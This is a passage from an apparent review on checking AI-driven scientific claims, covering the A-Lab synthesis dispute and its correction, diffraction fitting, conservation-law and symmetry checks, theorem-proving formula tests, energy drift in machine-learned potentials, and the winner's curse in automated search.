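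Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of Rwp can show by itself that a structure is even approximately right. For example, a model might fit a scan of 4,500 points and a million total counts with an Rwp of 10.0%, which makes the top of the fraction 10,000. A rival model is identical except that it predicts an extra peak, 20 points wide and 50 counts high, where the scan shows only a flat background of 100 counts. The missing peak adds 50²/100, or 25, at each of the 20 points, and the total of 500 raises Rwp only to 10.2%. Anyone who looked at the plot would notice the missing peak, but slightly wrong widths for the large peaks could raise Rwp by more without casting doubt on the structure.

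### Ordered and disordered crystals

A peak of that size can show whether a laboratory has made its target. The Materials Project, a database of DFT calculations, lists a form of Mg₃NiO₄ in which the metals are *ordered*, with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of the faces. In a *disordered* crystal of the same composition, the metals occupy the same sites at random, so each site has a one-in-four chance of holding nickel. The unit cell is practically the same size in both.

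The two crystals differ at 21.1°, where only the ordered one has a peak. At this angle, X-rays scattered from planes a full cell apart are in step, but those from the plane of atoms halfway between are exactly out of step with them. In the ordered crystal, one plane has a nickel and a magnesium atom per cell, and the halfway plane has two magnesium atoms. The scattering from the oxygen atoms cancels, which leaves the difference between the scattering from one nickel and one magnesium. At low angles an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. The nickel ion has 26 and the magnesium ion 10, so the amplitude is roughly proportional to the difference, 16, and the height of the peak to its square. In the disordered crystal all the planes are the same on average, so their waves cancel and there is no peak.

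X-rays therefore distinguish the two forms of Mg₃NiO₄, but only because nickel has so many more electrons than magnesium. In another A-Lab target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the metals that may be ordered or disordered are tin and antimony, whose ions both have 46 electrons. Ordering them lowers the crystal's symmetry, but the extra peaks are very weak, and Leeman and colleagues found the calculated patterns of the two forms almost identical. A measured pattern that fits the ordered form well will fit the disordered one about equally well, so a laboratory claiming to have made the ordered form needs evidence from another instrument.

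### How the A-Lab made and identified its products

The A-Lab's targets came from calculations. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, began with compounds that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning they had no entry in the ICSD. They kept those on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. Removing compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements, and compositions that appeared in two collections of experimental results, left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would be stable in air, and the researchers chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

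For each target, a machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published procedures used similar known materials to suggest up to five sets of ingredients, much as a chemist might start by analogy. A second model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dried the slurry and heated it for four hours. They then ground the product to a powder and loaded it into a diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

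A neural network identified the phases in each scan. The software ran it 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and chose the phase that came up most often. It used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. A second program then did a Rietveld refinement to confirm the result and estimate how much of each phase was present.

The network needed a target's diffraction pattern to recognise it. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the researchers simulated them from the DFT structures. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplementary notes that PBE, the approximation behind these structures, makes unit cells 4.3% too large in volume on average. They trained further models to correct this, which cut the volume error on a set of test structures from 4.02% to 1.78%. The remaining error is about 0.6% in length, enough to move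 a peak at 43° by about a quarter of a degree. The instrument was therefore not a fully independent check on the simulator, because the software compared the powder's measured pattern with one derived from the same calculations that had suggested the target.

The refinement program learned by trial and error. It earned a reward when it lowered Rwp and a penalty when it took too many steps without doing so, but the reward didn't depend on whether another material would explain the scan better. Its training data were eight patterns from separately made samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. In tests on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, it recovered the right proportions, 56% and 44% by weight. The A-Lab's products were harder to analyse because they could contain leftover ingredients and by-products, as well as a target for which the program had no measured pattern.

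If none of the first recipes produced a powder that was more than half target, an active-learning algorithm called ARROWS³ designed new ones. It assumes that solids react in pairs, and it avoids reactions whose products are so stable that they would release little energy in forming the target. For example, the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ stalled at two phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom in forming it. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield reached 75%. It improved the yield for nine targets in all. Because the algorithm used the phases reported by the software, a misidentified product could also cause errors in its choice of which reactions to avoid.

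The paper first appeared under the title *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Its main claim was that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The researchers made two more by heating one mixture to a higher temperature and by regrinding and reheating another.

Some of the failures pointed to errors in the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a compound that chemists have often made, although DFT puts it 120 meV per atom above the hull. If the calculated energy of LaMnO₃ were low enough to match its known stability, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be on the hull. Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of their failures to errors of this kind. The diffractometer worked as a check on the simulator here because LaMnO₃ was a familiar material with a known diffraction pattern.

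### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, challenged the results soon after the paper came out. In January 2024, he and colleagues there and at Princeton posted a full critique as a preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*. Leeman and colleagues published the final version in *PRX Energy* that March, concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

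Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the diffraction patterns from the published plots and refitted many of them with the same software that the A-Lab used. Reconstructed data are less precise than the originals, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. They reviewed all 43 products, including the two made with human help. The A-Lab had classified 36 as successes and seven as partial successes, with less than 50% of the target by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 successes.

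| Problem | Number of the 36 affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to establish the structure or purity | 18 |
| The fitted structure is not the one that the A-Lab set out to make | 8 |
| There is no evidence for the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Ba₂ZrSnO₆ is an example of a poor fit, because the published model left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting ingredients and two known compounds, BaSnO₃ and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃. BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ has the same composition as the target, but its tin and zirconium are disordered. In their fit it made up only 21% of the powder by weight, which is well below the A-Lab's threshold of 50% even if the disordered compound is counted as the target.

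The fit for Mg₃NiO₄ was better, but it was to a different crystal. The structure file published with the paper had the magnesium and nickel disordered, and the peak at 21.1° that ordering would produce was absent. Leeman and colleagues also used the size of the unit cell to estimate the composition. In a mixed crystal of magnesium and nickel oxides, the width of the cell changes almost in proportion to the share of nickel, a rule known as Vegard's law. The cell is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. So the robot had probably mixed the metals in the intended ratio, but the product was a disordered solid that chemists had studied for years.

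Five other targets were ordered versions of lead-antimony compounds that chemists had described in 1985 and 1986. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used in a form containing tin.

The way the A-Lab chose its targets made such rediscoveries likely. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the properties of an ordered crystal are much easier to calculate than those of a disordered one. If the real material is disordered, the ordered version in the database may have no match in the ICSD, so the database marks that version as theoretical even though chemists have already made a compound with the same composition. A novelty search that compares exact structures will therefore miss many known compounds unless it also looks for disordered versions.

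Leeman and colleagues also objected to the test the A-Lab applied. They argued that showing a target can fit a pattern is not enough if known materials fit it as well or better. In their view, a chemist should first try to explain the pattern with the starting ingredients and the known compounds they could form, and claim a new material only if that fails. By this standard, they accepted three products, MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉, as matching their predicted structures, though two had very poor fits. The success rate would then be 3 in 58, or 5%, with no discoveries, because other researchers had reported all three materials between 2021 and 2023.

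### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group behind the A-Lab, answered Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement" and offered new evidence that the products contained the right elements. That evidence helps establish the products' composition but reveals little about their structure. As Leeman and colleagues explain, most measurements of composition average over a large part of the sample. A powder of unreacted ingredients in the right proportions would pass the same test.

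Szymanski and colleagues published a formal correction in 2026. They had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues report that the platform had reached the right conclusion in 36 of its 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known phases. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. This explains why the correction starts from 40 successes and not 41. The claim went from 41 of 58 targets to 40 of 57 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, and then to 36 of 57, or 63%, without the four inconclusive results. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 successes in the critique, which included the two compounds made with human help.)

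The correction also changed what the paper claims about novelty. Szymanski and colleagues say they used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the title of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. At the end of the abstract, where they praise artificial intelligence, they changed "autonomous materials discovery" to "autonomous materials synthesis". They also acknowledge that other researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

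The critics were largely right about novelty. The dispute over identity is harder to settle, partly because the two groups count successes differently. The corrected article counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either the ordered target or a partly disordered version with the same overall composition and crystal structure. Szymanski and colleagues defend this on the grounds that DFT databases cannot represent a site that is part nickel and part magnesium. Mg₃NiO₄ can therefore count as a success for them and a failure for Leeman and colleagues, even if both groups agree on how the atoms in the sample are arranged.

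The groups do disagree about the poor fits. Szymanski and colleagues say that for each of the 36 confirmed compounds, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. They had the original data, and they compared the target with other known phases, as the critics had asked. This is good evidence that most of the powders contained something with the target's composition and basic structure. It is weaker evidence for the predicted ordering, since the "target" in a fit could be a disordered version. It also does not show that the samples were pure, and Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many contained prominent by-products.

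The difference between the two definitions affects what can be concluded about DFT from the A-Lab's results. The calculations predicted that ordered crystals would be stable at absolute zero, but in a furnace the entropy of random mixing favours disorder, by about 31 meV per atom for Mg₃NiO₄ at 1,000 °C. A disordered product could therefore mean that entropy outweighed a correctly calculated energy, or that the calculated energy was wrong. Such a product may be good enough for someone who wants a recipe for a powder of a given composition, but a 63% success rate that includes disordered products is hard to interpret as a test of whether DFT can identify stable ordered crystals. Szymanski and colleagues also found no clear relation between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it, although all the targets were on or close to the hull, so a trend would have been hard to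 detect.

### CAMEO: a narrower claim with more checks

An earlier system, CAMEO, used diffraction for a less demanding task. *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* (Kusne and colleagues, 2020) describes how it chose the measurements at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The researchers had already made the samples by depositing a thin film of germanium, antimony and tellurium whose composition varied across the wafer, giving 177 compositions to choose from. Alloys of these elements can store data by switching between a crystalline state and a glassy one, and the aim was to find the composition with the largest optical difference between the two states.

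CAMEO first mapped the phases. After each measurement, it grouped nearby compositions with similar diffraction patterns and estimated how likely each unmeasured composition was to belong to each group. It then directed the beam to the composition that would most reduce the expected errors in the map. Once the map was good enough, the algorithm moved on to the optical property. It fitted a separate statistical model to each region, because a property can change abruptly at the boundary between phases, and it took those boundaries into account when searching for the best composition. An expert extracted the optical values from the raw measurements.

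After 19 rounds, CAMEO found Ge₄Sb₆Te₇, whose composition lies near a boundary between phases. The optical difference between the material's two states was up to three times that of Ge₂Sb₂Te₅, a standard material for phase-change memory.

The diffraction patterns only had to show where on the wafer the structure changed, and grouping similar patterns does not require a correct model of each crystal. A misplaced boundary could have slowed the search or made it miss a better composition, but it could not by itself have made a poor material look good, because the performance figures came from optical measurements. Kusne and colleagues had also tested the method against an existing phase map for alloys of iron, gallium and palladium.

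They then examined the winning material, Ge₄Sb₆Te₇, with an electron microscope and found a fine mixture of two phases with aligned crystal lattices. A search based only on matching the film's diffraction pattern to one predicted compound could have missed this. They also built optical switching devices from Ge₄Sb₆Te₇ and from the standard material, and the new material again gave the larger contrast.

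## Conservation laws and other physical constraints as checks

A conservation law lets a researcher test several instrument readings against each other, because it limits what they can add up to. The check often requires little more than arithmetic, and it needs no simulator or list of candidate materials.

### Balances and residuals

To apply a conservation law, a researcher first chooses a boundary, such as the wall of a flask, and accounts for everything that crosses it or changes inside it. Over any period,

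in − out + generation − accumulation = 0

Accumulation is the increase in the amount inside the boundary. Generation is the amount that processes inside the boundary create, minus the amount they destroy. Chemical reactions create and destroy molecules, but not electric charge or the atoms of any element, so the generation term is zero for charge and for each element. With measured values, the left side is rarely exactly zero. Its value is the *residual*, the amount by which measured or computed quantities fail to satisfy an equation that should hold.

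Suppose a pump feeds liquid into a mixer at 100 grams a minute, and two pipes carry it out at 60 and 34. If the level in the mixer is steady, the residual is 100 − 60 − 34 = 6 grams a minute. Whether that is too much depends on the meters. If the inlet reading has a standard deviation of 2 grams a minute, each outlet reading has one of 1, and the errors are independent, the residual has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1² + 1²) = √6, or about 2.4. The chi-square test squares the residual and divides by its variance:

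χ² = 6² / 6 = 6.0

If the meters are working properly and nothing leaks, random error pushes this figure above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 3.84 as the limit, the balance fails the check.

This test is part of process data reconciliation, which chemical plants have used since the 1960s. The software finds the flows that balance exactly with the smallest corrections, measured in standard deviations. Here it would change the flows to 96, 61 and 35. The corrections are 2, 1 and 1 standard deviations, and their squares add up to 6, the same χ² as before. The limit is higher for a plant with more balances, such as 7.81 for three independent balances with every flow measured.

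A bad meter, a leak or a slowly filling mixer could each explain the missing 6 grams, and a single balance can't show which of the three meters is wrong, if any is. The test also misses errors that keep the flows in proportion, so the balance still closes if every meter reads 3% high. It also requires every flow to be measured independently. If one outlet has no meter and the software calculates its flow by subtraction, the balance will close whatever the other two meters read.

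### Counting carbon and electrons

Suppose a self-driving laboratory is looking for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into fuel. An electric current drives the reaction in a cell, and software identifies the products and their amounts. In one run, the cell converts 100 millimoles (mmol) of carbon dioxide. The software reports 60 mmol of carbon monoxide (CO), 25 of methane (CH₄) and 5 of ethylene (C₂H₄), and a separate sensor confirms that no hydrogen has formed. Ethylene has two carbon atoms per molecule, so the products contain 60 + 25 + 10 = 95 mmol of carbon, giving a carbon balance of 95%.

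Whether the residual of 5 mmol is acceptable depends on the measurement uncertainty. If each of the four amounts is uncertain by 3%, the residual has a standard deviation of 3.6 mmol, so χ² is 1.9 and the balance passes. If the uncertainty is 1%, χ² is 17, and some carbon is almost certainly missing. A fixed rule such as "accept anything above 95%" would give the same result in both cases.

Now suppose the software swaps the labels of carbon monoxide and methane. The carbon total is still 95, because each molecule has one carbon atom. But making a molecule of methane from carbon dioxide takes eight electrons, and making one of carbon monoxide takes two.

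| Product | Electrons per molecule | Correct amount (mmol) | Electrons needed (mmol) | Amount with labels swapped (mmol) | Electrons needed (mmol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO | 2 | 60 | 120 | 25 | 50 |
| CH₄ | 8 | 25 | 200 | 60 | 480 |
| C₂H₄ | 12 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | | 95 of carbon | 380 | 95 of carbon | 590 |

The power supply provides an independent measurement of the charge. At one ampere, delivering 380 mmol of electrons takes about 10 hours and delivering 590 mmol takes about 16, so the swap is easy to detect from the charge balance.

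The missing hydrogen matters because a molecule of hydrogen also takes two electrons. Suppose the cell made mostly methane and used 590 mmol of electrons, but the swapped labels lowered the apparent requirement to 380 mmol. Without the hydrogen sensor, a chemist could explain the gap by assuming that the cell had also made 105 mmol of hydrogen. Extra hydrogen can't explain the opposite error, because if the reported products need 590 mmol and the supply delivered 380 mmol, adding another product increases the shortfall.

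The charge can also narrow down what happened to the missing 5 mmol of carbon. If the carbon dioxide dissolved and became carbonate, it took no electrons, and the expected charge stays at 380 mmol. If it became formic acid, the expected charge is 390 mmol, and if it became methane that leaked away, it is 420 mmol. Telling carbonate from formic acid would require measuring the products to about 1%, since an uncertainty of 3% in each amount makes the expected charge uncertain by about 7 mmol.

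Many different mixtures can pass both balances. A mixture of 50 mmol of carbon monoxide, 5 of methane and 20 of ethylene has four times as much ethylene as the original, but it also contains 95 mmol of carbon and needs 380 mmol of electrons. Isomers are harder still to distinguish because they contain the same atoms. Acetone and propanal both have the formula C₃H₆O, and both take 16 electrons to make from carbon dioxide. If the software mistakes one for the other, every elemental balance and the charge balance will still close. An energy balance could in principle tell them apart, because their energies differ by about 30 kilojoules per mole. For one millimole, however, that is 30 joules, which would be too small to detect among the roughly 110,000 joules that a cell running at 3 volts would use in this experiment. A chemist would separate the molecules by chromatography instead.

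Conservation laws can therefore reject a claim, but they can't single out the true one from all the claims that have the same totals.

### Units, thermodynamics and symmetry

Of the other physical constraints that can serve as checks, the easiest to apply is dimensional consistency, which requires both sides of an equation to have the same units. For the period T of a pendulum of length L under gravity g, the formula T = L/g fails because it gives a time squared. T = √(L/g) passes, but the period for small swings is 2π√(L/g), more than six times longer. The check cannot detect a wrong or missing factor that has no units, such as 2π. It is also weak for formulas with fitted constants, because a program can give a constant whatever units make the equation consistent.

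Thermodynamics sets limits on what a process can do. Splitting carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen takes at least 1.33 volts under standard conditions. If an AI scientist reports a cell that does it at 1.0 volt, either a measurement is wrong or the cell has another source of energy, such as light. A report of 2.5 volts could also be false, but this limit would not expose it.

*Detailed balance* requires each reaction step in a system at equilibrium to run forwards as often as backwards. Suppose a substance can change from form A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If at equilibrium there is twice as much B as A and three times as much C as B, there must be six times as much C as A, so the equilibrium constant for the last step must be 1/6. A model that fits each step separately might give 1/4, which would imply that molecules circulate forever in one direction with nothing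 to drive them. A living cell can sustain such a circulation by consuming fuel, so a researcher needs to know that the system is at equilibrium before using the test.

Testers can use symmetry to check a model's predicted molecular energies without taking new measurements. The energy of an isolated molecule does not depend on which way it faces, so the model should predict the same energy after the molecule is rotated. Swapping the labels of two identical atoms should also leave the predicted energy unchanged. A model that fails either test has an error, but passing both does not show that its predictions are correct, because a model that gives every molecule an energy of zero would also pass.

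### Testing a formula against a theory

A scientific theory contains many constraints, and software can test a proposed formula against all of them. The system in *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) starts with symbolic regression, in which a program combines variables, constants and operations to find formulas that fit the data. A theorem prover then tries to derive each formula from the equations of the accepted theory, which serve as axioms. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation-discovery programs, calls this approach "generate-then-test".

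If the prover cannot derive a formula, AI-Descartes can still estimate how far the formula's predictions are from those of the theory. One of its tests was Kepler's third law, which gives the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other from their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance d between them:

p = √[4π²d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))]

where G is the gravitational constant. The axioms were Newton's law of gravity and a few equations about circular motion. For the solar system, the regression found p = √(0.1319d³), which matches the data to within 0.7%. The masses do not appear in it. The Sun is so much heavier than the planets that the total mass hardly varies from one planet to the next, and the constant absorbs it. AI-Descartes detects this by widening the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten and recalculating the largest disagreement with the theory. The disagreement grew when the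 masses changed, a sign that the formula would fail for heavier bodies.

The theory also changed the ranking of formulas for binary stars, pairs of stars that orbit each other. Someone with only the data would have chosen a long, convoluted formula that came within 0.15% of every measurement over √[d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)], which was off by up to 0.53%. But measured against the theory at the same points, the long formula was off by 0.50% and the short one by only 0.08%. The short formula nearly matches the exact law, in which the coefficient of m₁ is 1 in these units.

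A formula can fit the data well and still predict something impossible. Cornelio and colleagues fitted formulas to measurements of how much methane sticks to mica at different gas pressures. The best formula with two fitted constants was off by at most 4.9%, but it gives a negative amount of methane at very low pressures. The prover showed that another formula, which was off by at most 12.6%, follows from the axioms of Irving Langmuir's standard theory, in which each site on the surface holds at most one molecule.

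Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, combined the two stages. Their system, AI-Hilbert, searches for a formula that is close to both the data and the axioms, provided that the formula and axioms are polynomials. When it finds a formula that follows from the axioms, it also returns a certificate that anyone can check by multiplying out brackets.

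A simple example shows how a certificate works. An object goes round a circle of circumference C at speed v, completing f laps a second, so each lap takes a time T. Two axioms are v − Cf = 0 and fT − 1 = 0. The proposed law is vT − C = 0, and the certificate is

vT − C = T(v − Cf) + C(fT − 1)

Both brackets on the right are zero according to the axioms, so the left side must be zero too. AI-Hilbert finds the multipliers, here T and C, by solving an optimisation problem. For laws that follow from equations alone, it can do this with linear programming, a standard technique. Even so, setting up the problem for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves took about four hours on a computer with 640 gigabytes of memory, although solving it took only seven seconds.

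### When the axioms are wrong

A formula derived from axioms can still be false if one of the axioms is false. In another of Cornelio and colleagues' tests, on isobutane in a porous material called silicalite, the prover derived a formula from Langmuir's axioms that missed one of the measurements by 51%. Two of the other formulas had largest errors of 10% and 14%, so a laboratory that accepted only derivable formulas would have kept the worst candidate. The derived formula probably failed because the axioms assume a single kind of site, which does not describe silicalite. The two more accurate formulas have the form that Langmuir's theory predicts for a surface with two kinds of site.

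Cornelio and colleagues also deliberately replaced the axiom that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which is why moving clocks run slow. They assumed instead that light gains speed from the motion of its source, like a ball thrown from a moving vehicle. The theorem prover confirmed that the altered axioms were consistent with each other, although they imply that moving clocks do not slow down. Every formula that the regression had found in atomic clock measurements disagreed with them. The researchers took this as evidence against the new axiom because they trusted the clocks. If they had trusted the axiom instead, they would have rejected the formulas.

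Contradictory axioms cause a different problem, because anything follows from them. Suppose the list contains both fT − 1 = 0 and fT − 2 = 0. Then for any polynomial q at all,

q = q(fT − 1) − q(fT − 2)

is a valid certificate that q = 0. Every proposal passes. AI-Hilbert deals with this by limiting how many axioms a derivation may use and letting the data choose among them. Cory-Wright and colleagues gave it the correct axioms for the moving clock along with the false one about light. It dropped the false one and recovered Einstein's formula. It had help, though, because they had told it that one of two particular axioms had to go.

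The researchers gave AI-Hilbert no such hint when they added a false formula to the axioms for Kepler's law. That formula ignores the mass of the lighter body, which makes almost no difference for a planet but a large one for a star. Using data from four binary stars, AI-Hilbert discarded the formula and derived Kepler's law. Measurements from the solar system would have helped much less, because the false formula is nearly right for planets.

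More data can make up for a missing axiom. With a complete set of axioms, AI-Hilbert can derive Kepler's law from no data. Without the axiom that locates the centre of mass, it needed 46 data points, and with no axioms it needed 71. These points came from the true formula and contained no noise, so a real experiment would probably need more.

For most of science nobody has written out the axioms in a form that a computer can use, and the accepted theories do not all fit together. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, give quantum mechanics and gravity as an example of two that conflict. Some systems, such as AI-Newton, build up a theory from the data and need no axioms to begin with, according to *ERBench*. They cannot inherit a false axiom, but they also have no outside theory to check their formulas against. (Textbook axioms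 would be no help in the simulated worlds with altered physics that some researchers use to test AI.)

### When the law is part of the model

Many researchers build a conservation law into a model so that it cannot make predictions that break the law. A *Hamiltonian neural network* learns a single function H(q, p), the energy of a system with position q and momentum p. It does not predict the motion directly. Instead it calculates the motion from Hamilton's equations:

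dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which H changes along the predicted path is therefore

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂q) = 0

The two terms cancel for any function H, even a badly wrong one. Suppose a network learns the motion of a weight on a spring but overestimates the spring's stiffness by 20%. The predicted energy stays constant, but the predicted period is about 9% too short. If the real spring loses energy to friction, the network will still predict that the weight oscillates forever. Checking that the network conserves energy would reveal neither mistake. That check can still expose an error in the program that steps the motion forward in time, but the learned energy function needs a different test, such as comparing the predicted period with a measured one.

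Building the law into the model is often a good idea, since it rules out a large class of errors and reduces the amount of data the model needs. But the model's agreement with the law is then no longer evidence that its results are correct. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues similarly note that such networks assume the physical law rather than discover it. Data reconciliation has the same limitation. The software adjusts the measured flows until they balance, so the evidence about whether the measurements fit the law is the size of the corrections.

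A weaker way to include a law is to penalise violations during training. *Physics-informed neural networks* learn the solution of a known equation this way, with a penalty that grows with the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. Training reduces the residual at the points where the software calculates it, but does not force it to zero. A large residual at other points is therefore a warning that the network has not solved the equation. As with an ordinary simulator, the equation itself may be wrong even if the residual is small everywhere.

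### Energy drift in simulated water

Machine-learned interatomic potentials, the surrogates for DFT, traditionally calculate the force on each atom from how the predicted energy changes when the atom moves. This makes the forces *conservative*, meaning that they do no net work if the atoms move about and return to where they started. Calculating forces this way typically makes a prediction two to three times slower, so some newer models predict the forces directly. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) tested what happens when the predicted forces don't have to match the changes in an energy.

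One of their tests looks at pairs of atoms. If moving the first atom slightly to the right changes the rightward force on the second by a certain amount, then moving the second by the same distance must change the rightward force on the first by that amount. All these responses together form a matrix J, which has to be symmetric if the forces are conservative. The test measures how large the asymmetric part is:

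λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged, and the bars mean the overall size of a matrix. λ is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. For liquid water, λ was 0.004 for PET-NC, a direct-force model that Bigi and colleagues trained, and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model.

These numbers look harmless, but the errors build up. The researchers simulated water at about 300 kelvin, isolated from its surroundings, so its total energy should have stayed constant. With conservative forces the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With PET-NC the water heated up at about 7,000 billion degrees per second, and with ORB about ten times faster. Molecular simulations cover very short times, so a more useful unit is the picosecond, a trillionth of a second. PET-NC's water gained about 7 degrees per picosecond and ORB's about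 70, enough to take it past the boiling point in roughly one picosecond. (ORB was at a disadvantage, because it had not trained on this set of water data.)

An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning that PET-NC's errors can add energy to the water, which the errors of the conservative version of the same model cannot do. The average error in PET-NC's forces was 24.8 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 19.4 for the conservative version. Someone might accept that 28% increase in return for PET-NC's extra speed.

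The usual remedy for a drifting temperature is a *thermostat*, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds during the simulation, but in this case it can hide the fault. A thermostat that controlled only the total energy of motion kept ORB's water within about 1 degree of 300 kelvin on average, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. A thermostat that acts on each atom separately fixed both temperatures, but at the strength required, it slowed the movement of molecules through the liquid by a factor of about five.

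Bigi and colleagues found a better solution with a model that can calculate both direct and conservative forces. Their simulation uses the fast direct forces for most steps and corrects them with conservative forces every eighth step. Its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and it took only about 20% longer than a simulation using direct forces alone.

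Some violations of symmetry are easier to repair. The forces within an isolated group of atoms should add up to zero, or the group would start to move by itself. Forces that a model predicts directly may not, so ORB subtracts the excess. The total is then zero however inaccurate the individual forces are, so it can no longer serve as a test.

### Missing terms

A balance can also fail because the researcher has left something out. In a simulation with a thermostat, the energy of the atoms is not supposed to stay constant, because the thermostat adds and removes heat. Only a total that includes this heat should be constant. The electrolysis cell could similarly lose carbon through its membrane, or gain some if the electrode contains carbon and slowly breaks down. (Running the cell on carbon dioxide labelled with a rare isotope would show whether the products came from the gas.)

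The best-known case in physics is beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus turns into another and emits an electron. If nothing else came out, the electron would carry practically the same energy every time. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons had a continuous range of energies up to a maximum. One explanation was that all the electrons started with the maximum energy and some lost part of it on the way out of the sample. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by putting radioactive bismuth in a calorimeter that would capture any lost energy as heat. The maximum was more than 1 million electronvolts, but they measured only about 0.35 million per decay, so most of the expected energy was missing.

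Niels Bohr was prepared to conclude that energy is conserved only on average, not in each beta decay. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen neutral particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the missing energy. Both ideas explained the heat measurement. But if energy were conserved only on average, some electrons should have exceeded the maximum energy, and none did.

An invisible particle with an adjustable energy could explain almost any shortfall, so closing the balance was weak evidence for Pauli's idea. The idea became more convincing in 1934, when Enrico Fermi used it to calculate how the electrons' energies should be distributed. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the reactions that neutrinos from a nuclear reactor caused in a tank of water. The equivalent step for the 5 mmol of carbon missing from the electrolysis cell would be to test the liquid for formic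 acid.

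## How search exploits the errors of a check

AI systems often score thousands of proposals so that researchers can follow up the best few. An oracle that is accurate on average can still mislead this search, because selecting the best scores also selects for errors in a proposal's favour.

Suppose 1,000 candidate crystals all lie exactly 30 meV per atom above the convex hull. A surrogate predicts their energies with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 meV per atom. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations below zero. The predicted energy of the top-ranked crystal is therefore about 65 meV per atom too low, which puts it 35 meV below the hull. With 10,000 such crystals, the lowest error is about 3.9 standard deviations below zero, and the top-ranked crystal appears to lie 47 meV below the hull,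 although its true energy is still 30 meV above it.

### How far to discount the winner

Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is partly merit and partly luck. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the split depends on their variances:

expected true value = score × σ²(true) / [σ²(true) + σ²(error)]

The statistical correction called *shrinkage* estimates each candidate's true value by moving its score toward the mean of all the candidates. When true values and errors have equal variance, on average half of the winner's apparent advantage over that mean is error. If true energies and errors both have a standard deviation of 20 meV, the best-scoring of 1,000 crystals will look about 92 meV better than average but will be only about 46 meV better.

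This effect is commonly called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces it to work by Harrison and March in 1984 and by Smith and Winkler in 2006, and shows that it gets worse when a system keeps every change that seems to help. Suppose each change an AI agent makes to a program lowers its performance by one point, and the test of each change has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. About 16% of the changes will still look like improvements, with an average measured gain of 0.53 points.

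*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best option from predicting how well it will do. Picking the top scorer can still be the right decision even if its score is a poor prediction of its performance. If every score is equally precise, shrinkage reduces them all by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, but unequal precision can change the ranking. With a true standard deviation of 1, a score of 3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6.

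The formula requires the mean and spread of all the candidates. Ding and colleagues warn that an AI scientist's claim may rest on a result selected afterwards from many attempts. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell how much to discount it.

### From lucky errors to exploited ones

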